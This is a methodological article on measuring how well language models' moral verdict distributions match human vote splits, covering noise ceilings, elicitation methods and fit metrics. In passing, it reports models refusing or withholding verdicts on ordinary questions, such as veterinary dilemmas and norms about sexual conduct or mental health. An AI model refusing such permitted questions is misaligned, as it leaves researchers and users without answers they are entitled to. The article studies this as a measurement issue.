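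Taking the observed 80 percent as the exact true share would give a score of 0.50, the lowest possible on these five votes. Only a prediction of exactly 80 percent reaches that score. The oracle predicts the true share, which might be 60 or 90 percent, so it usually scores worse. Using 0.50 as the target would penalize a model for failing to guess which five people voted.

The oracle can also miss a majority label, because the more popular verdict among a few voters may not be the more popular one in the population. Allen Institute for AI's *What's the BEST performance on your data?*, an online calculator for the method, gives two examples. The oracle's expected accuracy is 0.89 for a pair of items with votes of 1–3 and 4–0, but 0.76 for a pair with votes of 3–2 and 0–5, since a 3–2 majority could easily be an accident.

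Lourie and colleagues tested BEST on simulated votes, for which they knew the oracle's real score:

- When the simulation imitated the Anecdotes, the estimate was off by 0.1 percent on cross-entropy and 0.6 percent on F1.
- With three annotators per item, the errors were 1.1 percent on cross-entropy and 3.1 percent on F1.
- When the true shares came from a mixture of Dirichlet distributions, which breaks the assumption about the prior, the errors were 0.4 percent on cross-entropy and 0.8 percent on F1.

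These are small errors, but the simulated voters followed the multinomial model. The tests therefore say little about forums where people influence one another.

### How far early models fell short

Lourie and colleagues used BEST to evaluate BERT and RoBERTa, two language models that were current in 2020. They trained both on Scruples to predict the human votes, so the scores do not measure the models' own verdicts. The scores also do not measure how today's systems perform. The table gives the test scores of the best model on each measure.

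| | Anecdotes | Dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, equal probabilities | 1.609 | 0.693 |
| Cross-entropy, best model | 1.030 | 0.566 |
| Cross-entropy, BEST | 0.742 | 0.498 |
| F1, best model | 0.305 | 0.783 |
| F1, human | 0.490 | 0.804 |
| F1, BEST | 0.707 | 0.846 |

On the Dilemmas, the best model covered about two thirds of the distance from the score for equal probabilities to the BEST score. By that measure it seems to have done equally well on the Anecdotes, but equal probabilities are an easy baseline there, because more than half of all votes go to one verdict. A predictor that gave the overall vote frequencies for every story would score about 1.13, if the average story divides like the votes as a whole. Measured from that score, the best model covered only about a quarter of the distance. It thus learned much less from the long stories than from the short comparisons. Lourie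 and colleagues suggest that complex narratives were harder for it than basic ethical judgments.

People scored 0.490 in F1 on the Anecdotes, below the ceiling of 0.707. F1 here measures how well single answers match the majority labels. People score lower because each person gives their own view, while the oracle that sets the ceiling always gives the view that most people hold.

Suppose a population divides 60 to 40, and five voters determine the label. The label matches the population's majority about 68 percent of the time, which is therefore the oracle's accuracy. One more person, answering sincerely, agrees with the label only about 54 percent of the time. That person scores lower because they hold the minority view 40 percent of the time, not because they misunderstood the story. A model could therefore beat the human score by predicting the majority and still fall well short of the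 ceiling. Lourie and colleagues call human performance on such tasks misleadingly low, though they do not explain how they computed it for the Anecdotes.

### Comparing two halves of the voters

Split-half reliability estimates a ceiling without assuming any prior. Researchers randomly divide each item's raters into two groups, average each group's ratings, and measure how strongly the two averages correlate across items.

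Parkinson, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing*, estimated the reliability of 3,669 ratings of how safe 494 street scenes felt. They split the ratings in half at random 2,000 times, and the two halves had an average correlation of 0.356. To correct for each half having fewer ratings than the full set, they applied the Spearman–Brown formula, 2r/(1 + r), which gave a reliability of 0.525 for the full set. Even a perfect predictor's correlation with the average ratings would be only the square root of that reliability, which is 0.72, although the paper prints 0.737. Their own model's correlation was 0.262, a little over a third of this ceiling.

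The ceiling on a model's correlation with one half of the respondents is higher than the correlation between the two halves, because both halves contain sampling error and the model's predictions have none of their own. *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026) reports a case where a model's predictions of ideological differences correlated at 0.47 with one half of the survey respondents, while the two halves correlated at only 0.35 with each other. A noise-free and perfectly accurate prediction would reach the square root of 0.35, or 0.59.

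When researchers also sample the model's answers, the added noise lowers the ceiling. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026) approximates the new ceiling as the square root of the product of the human and model reliabilities. Correcting for both kinds of noise can also show how much of a poor result is due to noise. When Eriksson and colleagues made this correction, the models' average correlations with the differences between societies rose from 0.23–0.33 to 0.26–0.40, which is still weak.

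Split-half ceilings depend on how much the items differ as well as on the number of votes. With ten votes per dilemma and true shares spread evenly from 0 to 1, a perfect predictor would have an expected correlation of about 0.91. If the true shares are spread evenly from 0.4 to 0.6, the expected correlation is only 0.35, because most of the differences between the observed shares are due to chance. Correlations on a dataset of mainly divided stories will therefore look poor even for an excellent model. The split-half ceiling also covers only the order and relative spacing of the items, so a model that put every share 20 points too high could still have a perfect correlation.

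### Minimum error rates

A model that must guess the verdict of one randomly chosen person faces a different kind of limit. If 70 percent of people call an act wrong, the best guess is "wrong", which fails for the other 30 percent. This minimum error rate is called the Bayes error, and it equals one minus the true share of people who give the most common verdict.

Fano's inequality gives a related limit based on entropy, a measure of how widely answers are spread. It is H ≤ h(e) + e log₂(K − 1), where H is the entropy of the true shares, e is the error rate, K is the number of possible answers, and h(e) is the entropy of an event with probability e. For any given H, it gives the smallest possible e. This limit equals the Bayes error for dilemmas with only two possible answers and is looser when there are more.

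Both limits depend on the true shares, which are hard to estimate from a few votes. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (Inoshita, 2026) examined this problem on GoEmotions, a dataset of texts labeled for emotion by an average of 3.4 annotators each. With three annotators and five to ten plausible labels, the observed entropy is about one bit too low. For comparison, seven equally common labels have an entropy of 2.8 bits.

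Inoshita grouped the emotions into seven classes and estimated the minimum error with several statistical methods. Taking the observed shares as exact gave 0.258, and a Bayesian method that corrects for small samples gave 0.391. A standard classifier had an error rate of 0.388, which leaves plenty of room to improve by the first estimate but none by the second.

Inoshita also split the annotators into two groups, estimating the limit from one and measuring the classifier's error on the other, so that the classifier wasn't tested on the votes that had set the limit. The share of the error that no model could avoid still ranged from 38 to 103 percent, depending on the method. A share above 100 percent is impossible, so something in that estimate must be wrong. The only claim that held up in every check was that at least about a third of the error was unavoidable.

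BEST would also have too few votes on such data, even though its simulated error with three annotators was small. It is still the closest fit for comparing verdict distributions because it can score whole distributions. Split-half reliability shows how well a model could order the dilemmas, and the Bayes error shows how often a model must guess wrong about an individual.

### When a ceiling is wrong

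All these methods can fail if votes influence one another, as they may when forum users read earlier comments. Suppose this influence gives any two votes on a story a correlation of 0.05. 100 votes then carry about as much information about people's independent opinions as 17 votes cast independently, by the standard formula for correlated samples, n/(1 + (n − 1) × 0.05). BEST would greatly overstate the result's precision. Splitting the voters into halves would not expose the problem, because both halves would contain the same distortion and agree too closely. Both methods would make the ceiling too high.

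Careless annotators cause the opposite mistake. The methods treat some of their random clicks as error that no model could avoid, so a model appears closer to the best possible score than it is. Inoshita tried to remove this noise by estimating how often each annotator's answers were unrelated to the text. The correction lowered the estimated minimum error with some methods and raised it with others. Inoshita could not fully separate carelessness from the effects of having few annotators.

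In *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026) offer a more detailed model that separates the effects of item difficulty, annotator bias and situational noise. They found evidence of all three in a dataset where annotators judge whether one sentence follows from another. These effects are easier to separate when the same people judge many items, as paid annotators often do, but most forum threads lack that overlap.

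The prior can also be wrong, which matters most when there are few votes. For the 4–1 vote, a uniform prior gave an expected cross-entropy of 0.58. A prior worth ten votes on each side, which assumes that most dilemmas are close to evenly divided, would raise it to 0.65. BEST fits its prior to the whole dataset to avoid such arbitrary choices, but Inoshita argues that a single Dirichlet distribution cannot properly describe a dataset that mixes near-unanimous items with divided ones. The simulation by Lourie and colleagues suggests that a wrong prior need not do much harm, but their result applies to one mixture, and moral datasets may deviate more strongly from a single Dirichlet distribution.

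An accuracy ceiling applies to one population and to a predictor that sees only the dilemma. Wu and Bodhwani describe two equal groups, where 80 percent of one and 20 percent of the other prefer an option. Someone who doesn't know which group a voter belongs to can guess that voter's choice correctly only half the time, but knowing the group raises the ceiling to 80 percent. A ceiling from one group of voters also doesn't carry over to a population that mixes the groups differently.

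### How many votes are enough

In *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, Kohli (2026) found that a model needed fewer votes per item to match the human distribution than to learn which items divide people more than others. The dataset had 100 judgments per item on whether one sentence follows from another. Kohli trained the model on the share of votes for each label in random subsets of these judgments and compared the results with training on all 100. With training on majority labels as the baseline, three votes per item gave 81 percent of the possible improvement in matching the human distribution, and ten gave 91 percent. For learning which items divide people more, three votes gave 51 percent of the improvement, ten gave 74 percent and 20 gave 89 percent.

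A model can be trained with few votes per item because it learns from thousands of items, and their errors partly cancel. That doesn't happen when the model is evaluated on a single item. In Kohli's data, the entropy of three votes on an item correlated at only 0.44 with the entropy of all 100. The correlation rose to 0.74 with ten votes and 0.85 with 20.

Other studies reach similar numbers. *Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026) found that using more than 20 annotators per item did little to improve estimates of how polarized their opinions were. *SCRIBE* (2026) estimated that average ratings of word meaning would need about 14 raters per item to reach a reliability of 0.90, or 25 to 29 when raters saw the words in context. None of these studies used moral dilemmas, so the exact numbers may not transfer to them.

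Twenty votes may be enough to rank dilemmas by how much they divide people, but on an evenly divided dilemma their estimate of the true share is still off by 0.09 on average. Reducing the expected error to 0.05 takes about 64 votes, 0.02 takes about 400, and 0.01 takes about 1,600. Among the moral datasets, only MoralMoments, with an average of 406 votes per story, comes near an error of 0.02, and only if its voters judged independently. It also takes many votes to tell whether a single dilemma is evenly divided. A truly even split appears as 6–4 or wider 75 percent of the time with ten votes, and as 60–40 or wider about 6 percent of the time with 100 votes.

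Adding more dilemmas makes the average gap more stable but does not remove the part caused by having few votes on each dilemma. A perfect model tested on a million evenly divided dilemmas, with ten votes on each, would still have an average gap of 0.12.

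## Getting a verdict distribution out of a language model

The dataset includes people's votes, but researchers have to produce the model's verdict distribution themselves. The same model can look evenly divided or completely one-sided on the same dilemma, depending on the method they use.

### Probabilities of answer tokens

A language model writes text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Before writing each one, it assigns a probability to every possible token. Researchers can present a dilemma, ask the model to answer A or B, and read off the probabilities of those two letters. If A has a probability of 0.72 and B has 0.18, dividing each by their sum gives a split of 80 to 20. This takes one query and has no sampling error.

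*Look at the Text* (2024) explains why this was once the natural method. Models such as BERT, when trained for classification, could only assign probabilities to the options. Early general-purpose models such as GPT-3 followed instructions so poorly that their written answers were hard to interpret.

Today's chat models write clear answers, but the probabilities of the first token often don't match them. *My Answer is C* (2024) found large mismatches and raised particular doubts about using these probabilities on topics where models are likely to refuse. Suppose a reply will almost certainly begin "I can't judge this". The word "I" then takes nearly all the probability and leaves, say, 0.002 for A and 0.001 for B. Dividing each by their sum gives a split of 67 to 33, even though the model almost never answers the question. If a model reasons before answering, the first token isn't a verdict,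 and the reasoning has usually determined the verdict by the time the model gives it.

A model's token probabilities can be wrong even when the prompt contains the right distribution. Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024), in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, told models how likely a biased coin was to land heads and asked them to simulate a flip. The probabilities of "H" and "T" were far from the odds in the prompt. The results were much closer when the models wrote a sequence of 30 flips or stated the odds in words.

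### Repeated sampling and temperature

Researchers can also count the verdicts over many runs, as in the tuition case. This works even when a company does not reveal its model's token probabilities, but the result depends on the temperature, a setting that controls how strongly the model favours likely tokens. At temperature 1, the model draws tokens with their original probabilities. At any other temperature T, it raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. With two possible answers, a share q becomes

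q^(1/T) / (q^(1/T) + (1 − q)^(1/T)).

The table applies this formula to a model with an original split of 90 to 10.

| Temperature | Split between the verdicts | Chance that ten runs all agree |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75–25 | 6% |
| 1 | 90–10 | 35% |
| 0.7 | 96–4 | 65% |
| 0.4 | 99.6–0.4 | 96% |
| Close to 0 | 100–0 | 100% |

The model's original probabilities are the same in every row. The formula assumes the verdict is a single token. In a longer reply, temperature affects every token, so its effect on the verdict is harder to predict.

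Taubenfeld and colleagues collected 20 answers per scenario at temperature 1, while *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* collected 15 per story at temperature 0.4. The latter paper describes GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet as nearly deterministic, but even a model that splits 90 to 10 at temperature 1 would give the rarer verdict only about once in 244 runs at 0.4.

Using temperature 1 for every model avoids this problem, but large differences between models remain. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* tested ten models at temperature 1 and had them separately rate how acceptable each course of action was. Some models switched abruptly from never choosing an action to always choosing it as their ratings began to favour it. Others gave mixed verdicts over a wide range of ratings.

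### Spread that comes from the prompt

Wording and option order can also create a spread unrelated to doubt. If a model always picks the first option and researchers randomize the order, its verdicts will split about 50–50 over many runs. On a dilemma that divides people evenly, the gap between the model's distribution and the human one will be close to zero, even though the dilemma's content had no effect on the model's answers. Reporting the two orders separately would expose the problem, because one would give 100–0 and the other 0–100.

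Real models show milder versions of this. In *Diminished Diversity-of-Thought in a Standard Large Language Model* (2023), a GPT model preferred a kiss from a favourite film star to cash. When the researchers reversed the options, 54 percent of runs still chose the kiss and 46 percent chose the cash. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) found that reversing the options changed a model's verdict in 14.3 percent of high-ambiguity MoralChoice scenarios. Researchers commonly present both orders, as *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) did, so a preference for one position cancels out on average.

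The wording of a yes-or-no question can also change a model's verdict. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* asked models both whether they approved of an action and whether they opposed it. With reasoning switched off, Claude Sonnet 4.5 endorsed the same actions 91 percentage points less often when endorsing them required a "yes" than when it required a "no", although the study could use fewer of this model's answers than planned. Most of the difference came from a bias towards the word "no", and the rest from a bias towards the option printed last.

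Balancing the words and positions would cancel both effects, but not every bias. GPT-5.6-Luna, also without reasoning, showed almost no difference on the yes-or-no questions, but when neutral letters replaced "yes" and "no", it tended to affirm the proposed judgment, whether that was approval or opposition. Biases of this kind were largest on dilemmas where a model was close to a tie, which is also where a mixed result looks most like doubt.

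Repeating a single prompt does not show how much a model's verdicts depend on how the prompt is written. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, GPT-4.1 gave the same verdict three times in a row on 96.1 percent of AITA stories. But in a test on 100 stories, moving the instructions from the user's message to the system prompt, where developers put background instructions, changed 39 percent of its verdicts. That test used equal numbers of four verdict types, which overrepresented the less stable ones, so the figure for ordinary AITA stories is probably lower.

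### Free-form answers and a judge model

Researchers can avoid answer codes such as "yes" or "A" by letting the model reply in its own words and having a second model, the judge, sort the replies into verdicts. Taubenfeld and colleagues gave the judge each reply along with the two possible actions and asked which one the reply recommended. They checked 100 of the judge's decisions by hand and agreed with all of them, which is still compatible with an error rate of up to about 3 percent.

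Replies are easy to sort when they state a decision between two described actions. In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, two judge models from different companies agreed on 99.3 percent of replies and disagreed only on whether a reply contained a choice.

Open-ended advice is harder to sort into AITA's five verdicts. For *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, two people sorted 100 such replies, with extra ambiguous cases included, and agreed on 66.1 percent. They often disagreed about whether a reply blamed the narrator alone or everyone involved. When the only question was whether the narrator was at fault, agreement rose to 88.7 percent. A judge model's results on the five verdicts therefore depend partly on how it classifies replies that people classify differently.

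### Asking the model for the shares

A verbalized distribution is the model's written estimate of how people would divide, such as "A: 60%, B: 40%". It takes only one reply and doesn't require the model's answers to vary randomly, but it measures the model's prediction of other people's views, not its own verdict.

Meister and colleagues compared this method with token probabilities and with sequences of 30 answers. The model writes each sequence in a single reply, as if sampling from a population. They used opinion surveys and ratings of how likely people were to read certain books, and asked the models to answer as members of a group, such as Democrats. The table shows the average distance from the human distribution, which equals the gap when there are two options. Giving every option the same share scored 0.363.

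| Method | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0.550 | 0.455 | 0.495 |
| Token probabilities, temperature adjusted | 0.273 | 0.296 | 0.469 |
| Sequence of 30 answers | 0.278 | 0.318 | 0.328 |
| Stated shares | 0.229 | 0.291 | 0.244 |

Without adjustment, the token probabilities of all three models did worse than the uniform guess. Stated shares did best for each model. Part of the difference between the last two rows may come from the small sample, since even perfect random sampling would score 0.115 with only 30 answers. People did the same task on two of the three datasets and scored 0.250, worse than the 0.204 for GPT-4's stated shares. Meister and colleagues did not consider GPT-4's better score impressive, because people are known to be poor at predicting the opinions of political opponents.

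Ni and colleagues compared verbalized distributions with repeated sampling in 120 controlled settings, which varied the model's size, its style of reasoning, the dataset and whether the prompt included examples. The verbalized distribution did better in:

- 95.0 percent of settings on variance correlation, which measures whether the model's spread is larger on items that divide people more
- 92.5 percent on the gap for randomly chosen items
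- 98.3 percent on the gap for items with high disagreement, where the minority label had at least a third of the votes
- only 28.3 percent on finding the majority label

The data, on hate speech, emotions and chatbot helpfulness, included no moral dilemmas.

The sampling prompt also put that method at a disadvantage. Because it called for the most likely human label, even a model with a perfect estimate of how people had divided should have named the majority label in all ten runs. The sampling temperature of 0.6 or 0.7 made the answers even more one-sided. The results are good evidence that researchers should ask for shares when they want to predict human disagreement, but weaker evidence about how a model's own verdicts would divide if sampled.

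In *How Inclusively do LMs Perceive Social and Moral Norms?*, Galarnyk, Shah and colleagues (2025) showed 11 models 400 rules of thumb from Social Chemistry 101 and asked what share of people would agree with each. The models chose from five bands, from under 1 percent to over 90 percent. Their answers were usually closest to those of annotators under 30 and annotators earning $75,000 to $100,000 a year. But there were only 100 annotators, so some of the groups were probably small.

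The human annotators answered the same question, so Galarnyk and colleagues compared a model's guess about public opinion with people's guesses about it. They also reduced the 50 human answers per rule to the most common one, which removed the disagreement among annotators.

Prompt format strongly affected some models. On rules drawn from AITA, GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers were on average 1.66 bands away from the most common human answer with a plain prompt, but 0.56 away when a table described the options. Llama 3.1 8B's average distance rose from 0.81 to 2.45 when the prompt described the options without a table. GPT-4o's stayed between 0.90 and 0.92 in all three formats.

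### One answer from each of several models

Researchers can also take one answer from each of several models and treat the answers as votes. Taubenfeld and colleagues used ten models from different series to match the ten human votes they had for each scenario. Even where people were evenly split, an average of at least 83 percent of the models chose the same action. Among ten independent voters from an evenly divided population, that average would be about 62 percent. A check with eight models, each from a different developer, gave similar results.

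This kind of distribution describes the particular set of models chosen. If five models always accept an action and five always condemn it, the panel splits 50-50, but anyone who consults one of them gets the same verdict every time. Adding more models from a company whose models accept the action would shift the split without any model changing its answer.

### Refusals, neutral answers and forced choice

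Models often give no verdict when the prompt doesn't require one. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* gave four models AITA stories without any instructions, and 21 percent of the replies contained no verdict. The models blamed the narrator alone in 9.2 percent of replies, compared with 38.2 percent when the prompt required a verdict. Many replies offered support and practical advice instead.

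Taubenfeld and colleagues found in early trials that most models often called both actions possible. The researchers therefore limited replies to two sentences and required each to recommend exactly one action. The judge still could not classify 4 percent of replies, so the researchers dropped those. Human raters, however, could choose a neutral answer and did so in 7 percent of votes. The researchers counted each neutral vote as half a vote for each action. Excluding these votes did not change the main conclusions, but the study does not show how divided the models would have looked if they could also have given a neutral answer.

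How a study treats answers like "it depends" can greatly change the result. Suppose people split 55 to 45 over whether an act is acceptable. In 100 unrestricted runs, a model calls it acceptable 38 times and wrong twice, and answers "it depends" 60 times. The model's share of "acceptable" verdicts is 38% if every answer counts and 95% if the "it depends" answers are dropped.

- If researchers drop the 60 neutral answers, the split is 95–5 and the gap is 0.40.
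- If they count each neutral answer as half a vote for either side, the split is 68–32 and the gap is 0.13.
- If they forbid neutral answers and the model then calls the act acceptable in all 60 of those runs, the split is 98–2 and the gap is 0.43.

Dropping or forbidding neutral answers can make a model that often gives them look one-sided. Counting each one as half a vote for each side can hide one-sidedness, and a model that refused every time would get a perfect score on a dilemma that divides people evenly.

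Reporting neutral answers as a separate category avoids both problems. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025), which asked models to choose between patients for a transplant, measured indecision this way. Swapping the patients' positions changed which patient some models preferred but barely affected how often they were undecided.

However, wording still affects models' verdicts when they have more options. *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* (2026) offered 12 models a compromise and a reframed solution alongside the two original choices. All 12 chose the added options more often when the prompt emphasised resolving the conflict than when it was neutral.

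Refusals also tend to cluster on certain topics. In the study by Galarnyk and colleagues, most refusals concerned controversial rules, such as those about sexual conduct or mental health. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* left two veterinary dilemmas out of its main analysis because some companies' models refused to answer them. An average gap that leaves out refused dilemmas may therefore cover few of the topics people disagree on most.

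## Measures of fit and what each one misses

A measure of fit combines the human share p and the model share q from every dilemma into a score. The choice of measure can decide which model comes out best. The table gives the share of "acceptable" verdicts from people and from four invented models on the same four dilemmas.

| | Dilemma 1 | Dilemma 2 | Dilemma 3 | Dilemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
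| People | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Majority model | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Even-split model | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Reversed model | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Close model | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.20 |

The majority model always gives the more popular verdict, and answers "acceptable" on the tied dilemma. The reversed model is exactly as divided as people are, but it leans the wrong way. Here is how the four models score on four common measures, treating all the shares as exact:

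| | Majority | Even-split | Reversed | Close |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean gap (lower is better) | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.08 |
| Cross-entropy (lower is better) | Infinite | 0.69 | 1.64 | 0.48 |
| Variance correlation (higher is better) | Undefined | Undefined | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| Directional alignment, without the tie | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

The majority model scores slightly better than the even-split model on the mean gap but worse on cross-entropy. The reversed model has the worst mean gap but the best variance correlation. Directional alignment does not distinguish the majority model from the close model.

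### The gap and its relatives

The mean gap is the average of |p − q| over all dilemmas. Total variation distance extends this gap to dilemmas with more than two answers. It is half the sum of |pₖ − qₖ| over the answers k, and it equals the smallest fraction of a model's answers that would have to change for the two distributions to match.

Other papers use measures equivalent to total variation. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition in which teams predicted how annotators had divided over irony, sarcasm and similar questions. The organizers scored some of the predictions by Manhattan distance, which is total variation without the halving, so it is twice the gap when there are two answers. *Training and Evaluating with Human Label Variation* (Kurniawan, Mistica and colleagues, 2025) proposes soft accuracy, the overlap between the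 two distributions, which equals one minus the total variation. With two answers, a gap of 0.30 is a Manhattan distance of 0.60 and a soft accuracy of 0.70.

When few people vote, a model can sometimes lower the expected gap between its answer and the observed share by exaggerating the size of the majority. Suppose 90 percent of a population accepts an act and five people vote on it. A model that answers 0.90 has an expected gap of 0.118, while a model that answers 1.00 has an expected gap of 0.100, because all five voters accept the act 59 percent of the time.

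Squaring the differences removes this incentive. The soft Brier score, one of the measures in *Ensemble Diversity Optimization for Subjective Supervision* (2026), adds up (pₖ − qₖ)² over the answers and has its lowest expected value when the model gives the true share. But large errors dominate the average, because one gap of 0.5 counts as much as 25 gaps of 0.1.

### Cross-entropy and divergences

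For two answers, cross-entropy on soft labels (labels that keep the vote shares) is

−[p ln q + (1 − p) ln(1 − q)].

This measure heavily penalises a model that almost never gives a verdict many people gave. If the model never gives a verdict that even one person gave, the score is infinite, as it is for the majority model. Lourie and colleagues ran into the same problem, so their tables have no number for a baseline that put all its probability on one randomly drawn verdict.

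Researchers can avoid infinite scores by adding one imaginary run for each verdict, but the score then depends on how many real runs they made. The majority model would score 0.77 after 20 runs per dilemma and 1.11 after 100, although its behaviour is the same.

Researchers disagree about whether to use cross-entropy. Lourie and colleagues recommend it, or total variation, for questions that divide people. Leonardelli and colleagues dropped it from their competition, which had used it in earlier editions, because Rizzi and colleagues had shown that it has counterintuitive properties. Cross-entropy suits a model that outputs probabilities, since these are rarely exactly zero, but it is a poor choice for counts from repeated runs, where zeros are common.

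A perfect cross-entropy is not zero. It equals the entropy of the human shares, which averages 0.46 on the four dilemmas, so the close model's 0.48 is nearly perfect. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence subtracts this entropy:

KL(p‖q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

The close model scores 0.02, the even-split model 0.24 and the reversed model 1.19. KL divergence can be infinite, and swapping p and q changes its value.

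Jensen–Shannon divergence solves both problems by comparing each distribution with their average, m:

JS = ½ KL(p‖m) + ½ KL(q‖m).

Jensen–Shannon divergence runs from 0 to 1 when computed with base-2 logarithms, but it can make a poor match look good. Kurniawan and colleagues give the example of a model that answers 20–80 where people divide 50–50. The total variation distance is 0.30, but the Jensen–Shannon divergence is only 0.07, which becomes a similarity of 0.93 when subtracted from 1. They also prove that the divergence is never larger than the total variation distance.

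Some papers, including *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference* (2020), report the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is the square root of the divergence. Both are called "JSD". A model that always gives the same verdict on an evenly divided dilemma has a divergence of 0.31 and a distance of 0.56.

Adjusting a model's probabilities before scoring can also hide errors. Lourie and colleagues recommend temperature scaling, which rescales all of a model's probabilities to fit the human labels better. When they applied it to Scruples, several simple classifiers scored 1.609, the score for giving all five verdicts the same probability. Scaling is reasonable for finding out what a model has learned about the dilemmas, but it removes some of the one-sidedness that researchers may want to measure in the model's own verdicts.

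### Wasserstein distance for ordered answers

Suppose everyone rates an act 5 on a six-point scale of wrongness. One model always answers 4 and another always answers 1. Total variation is 1 for both models, because neither ever gives the human answer, but the first model's answer is closer to the human rating.

Wasserstein distance takes the order of the answers into account. *BoN Appetit Team at LeWiDi-2025* (2025) describes it as the minimum work needed to turn one distribution into the other, where work is the amount of probability moved times the distance. On a scale with steps of equal size, researchers can compute it by adding up the differences between the two cumulative distributions:

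W = Σⱼ |Pⱼ − Qⱼ|,

where Pⱼ and Qⱼ are the shares of human and model answers at or below point j. The first model scores 1 and the second scores 4. With only two answers, Wasserstein distance equals the gap.

The maximum distance depends on the length of the scale. The competition's overall winner scored 0.746 on sarcasm ratings from 1 to 6 and 1.200 on paraphrase ratings from −5 to 5. Dividing by the largest possible distances, 5 and 10, gives 0.15 and 0.12, so the paraphrase result is slightly better relative to its scale, even though its raw score looks worse.

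Wasserstein distance suits the five ordered bands of public agreement that Galarnyk and colleagues used, but not AITA's five verdicts, which have no natural order. "Everybody is in the wrong" and "nobody is in the wrong" could both go between blaming the narrator and blaming the other party, in either order.

### Variance correlation

Variance correlation measures whether a model is more divided on the dilemmas that divide people more. It is the Pearson correlation, across dilemmas, between the human variance p(1 − p) and the model variance q(1 − q). The correlation can be high even if the model is too one-sided on every dilemma.

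Ni and colleagues use the measure but give two examples of what it misses. In the first, a model accepts an act in 80 percent of runs when 20 percent of people accept it. The variance is 0.16 for both, but the majority verdicts are opposite. The reversed model makes this error on every dilemma with a majority and still has a correlation of 1.00.

In the second example, the human shares on two items are 0.4 and 0.5, and the model's are 0.1 and 0.2. The correlation is perfect although the model greatly underestimates the disagreement. The example is weaker than it looks, because any correlation between two items is either 1 or −1 unless one of the variables is constant, but the point also holds for larger samples. A model whose variance is always half the human variance has a perfect correlation on any number of dilemmas. On the four dilemmas above, its shares could be about 0.98, 0.88, 0.85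 and 0.05, so it would split 85–15 where people split evenly.

The gap can't replace variance correlation either. Ni and colleagues consider two items with human shares of 0.33 and 0.40. A model that answers 0.40 and 0.33 has a mean gap of 0.07 but ranks the wrong item as more divisive, while one that answers 0.15 and 0.40 has a larger mean gap, 0.09, but ranks the items correctly.

Variance correlation is undefined for models whose variance never changes, such as the majority and even-split models. Researchers who drop undefined results will therefore leave out some of the most extreme models.

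Kurniawan and colleagues tested how much the measures overlap by scoring randomly generated pairs of human and model distributions. Soft accuracy and a Jensen–Shannon score correlated with each other at above 0.9, so reporting both adds little. No other measure correlated at above 0.16 with entropy correlation, which is closely related to variance correlation. The simulated questions had 10 or 100 possible answers, and the predictions did not come from real models, so the exact figures may not apply to two-answer dilemmas.

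### Direction and majority labels

Taubenfeld and colleagues count a model as directionally aligned on a dilemma if

(p − 0.5)(q − 0.5) > 0,

which means that both shares are on the same side of one half. They average the result only over dilemmas where at least 80 percent of people agree, because a narrower majority among ten voters could easily be an accident.

Within that range, the measure detects the errors that most clearly break a social norm, but it doesn't capture how strongly the model favors one verdict. In the stolen candy case, a model that condemns the theft in 60 percent of runs scores the same as one that matches the human rate of 97 percent. An exact tie counts as a failure, so the even-split model scores zero.

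Majority-label F1 also reduces each distribution to its more popular verdict. Its formula is

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Ni and colleagues drop items where either share is exactly 0.5, so the even-split model has no items left to score. F1 also depends on which verdict counts as the positive one. Suppose most people accept the act in nine out of ten dilemmas, and a model always answers "acceptable". Its F1 is 0.95 if "acceptable" is the positive verdict and 0 if "wrong" is. Macro F1, which Lourie and colleagues use, averages the F1 scores for all verdicts, which gives 0.47 here.

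F1 and cross-entropy can favour different training methods on real moral data. When Lourie and colleagues trained BERT on the Anecdotes, training on vote shares gave a cross-entropy of 1.053 and an F1 of 0.212. Training on raw vote counts, which gives popular stories more weight, gave a worse cross-entropy, 1.074, but a better F1, 0.235. Both differences are small.

### Separating side from spread

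The gap mixes two errors, leaning the wrong way and being divided to the wrong degree. A simple calculation separates them. Let a be the human consensus level, max(p, 1 − p), and let b be the model's agreement with itself, max(q, 1 − q). Then

gap = error of spread + error of side.

The error of spread is |b − a|, the gap that would remain if the model leaned the same way as people but stayed just as divided. The error of side is zero if the model and people lean the same way, or if either is evenly split. If they lean in opposite directions, it is 2 × min(a, b) − 1.

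Suppose 90 percent of people choose the first of two actions and a model chooses it in 20 percent of runs. The gap is 0.70. Reversing the model's answers would raise its share to 80 percent and reduce the gap to 0.10, which is the error of spread. The other 0.60 is the error of side.

Removing the absolute value from the error of spread gives the signed over-concentration, b − a. A positive value means the model is overconfident, and a negative value means it is falsely divided. The table shows the averages for the four models.

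| | Majority | Even-split | Reversed | Close |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error of side | 0 | 0 | 0.53 | 0 |
| Error of spread | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0 | 0.08 |
| Signed over-concentration | +0.24 | −0.26 | 0 | −0.05 |

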